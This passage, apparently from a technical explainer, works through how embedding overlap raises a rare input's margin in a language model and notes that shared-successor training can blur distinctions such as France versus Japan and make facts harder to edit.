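In the earlier example with frequencies 0.75 and 0.25 and an overlap of 0.8, the rare input's margin was −0.35 because the two inputs had different outputs. If both have the same output, the rare input's margin becomes

η (p_2 + r p_1) = 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.85

with η = 1. Without any overlap it would be only 0.25. Even if the rare input never appeared in training, the overlap alone would give it a margin of 0.6. A model that has learned what follows "car" can in this way make a good guess about "truck".

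Training increases this kind of overlap by moving the embeddings of inputs that share successors closer together. This is a problem when similar tokens need different answers. "France" and "Japan" come before many of the same words in ordinary text, so their embeddings should move closer together, but the model must distinguish them to name their capitals. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage may also make individual facts harder to edit or remove and may lead models to make false links between related things.
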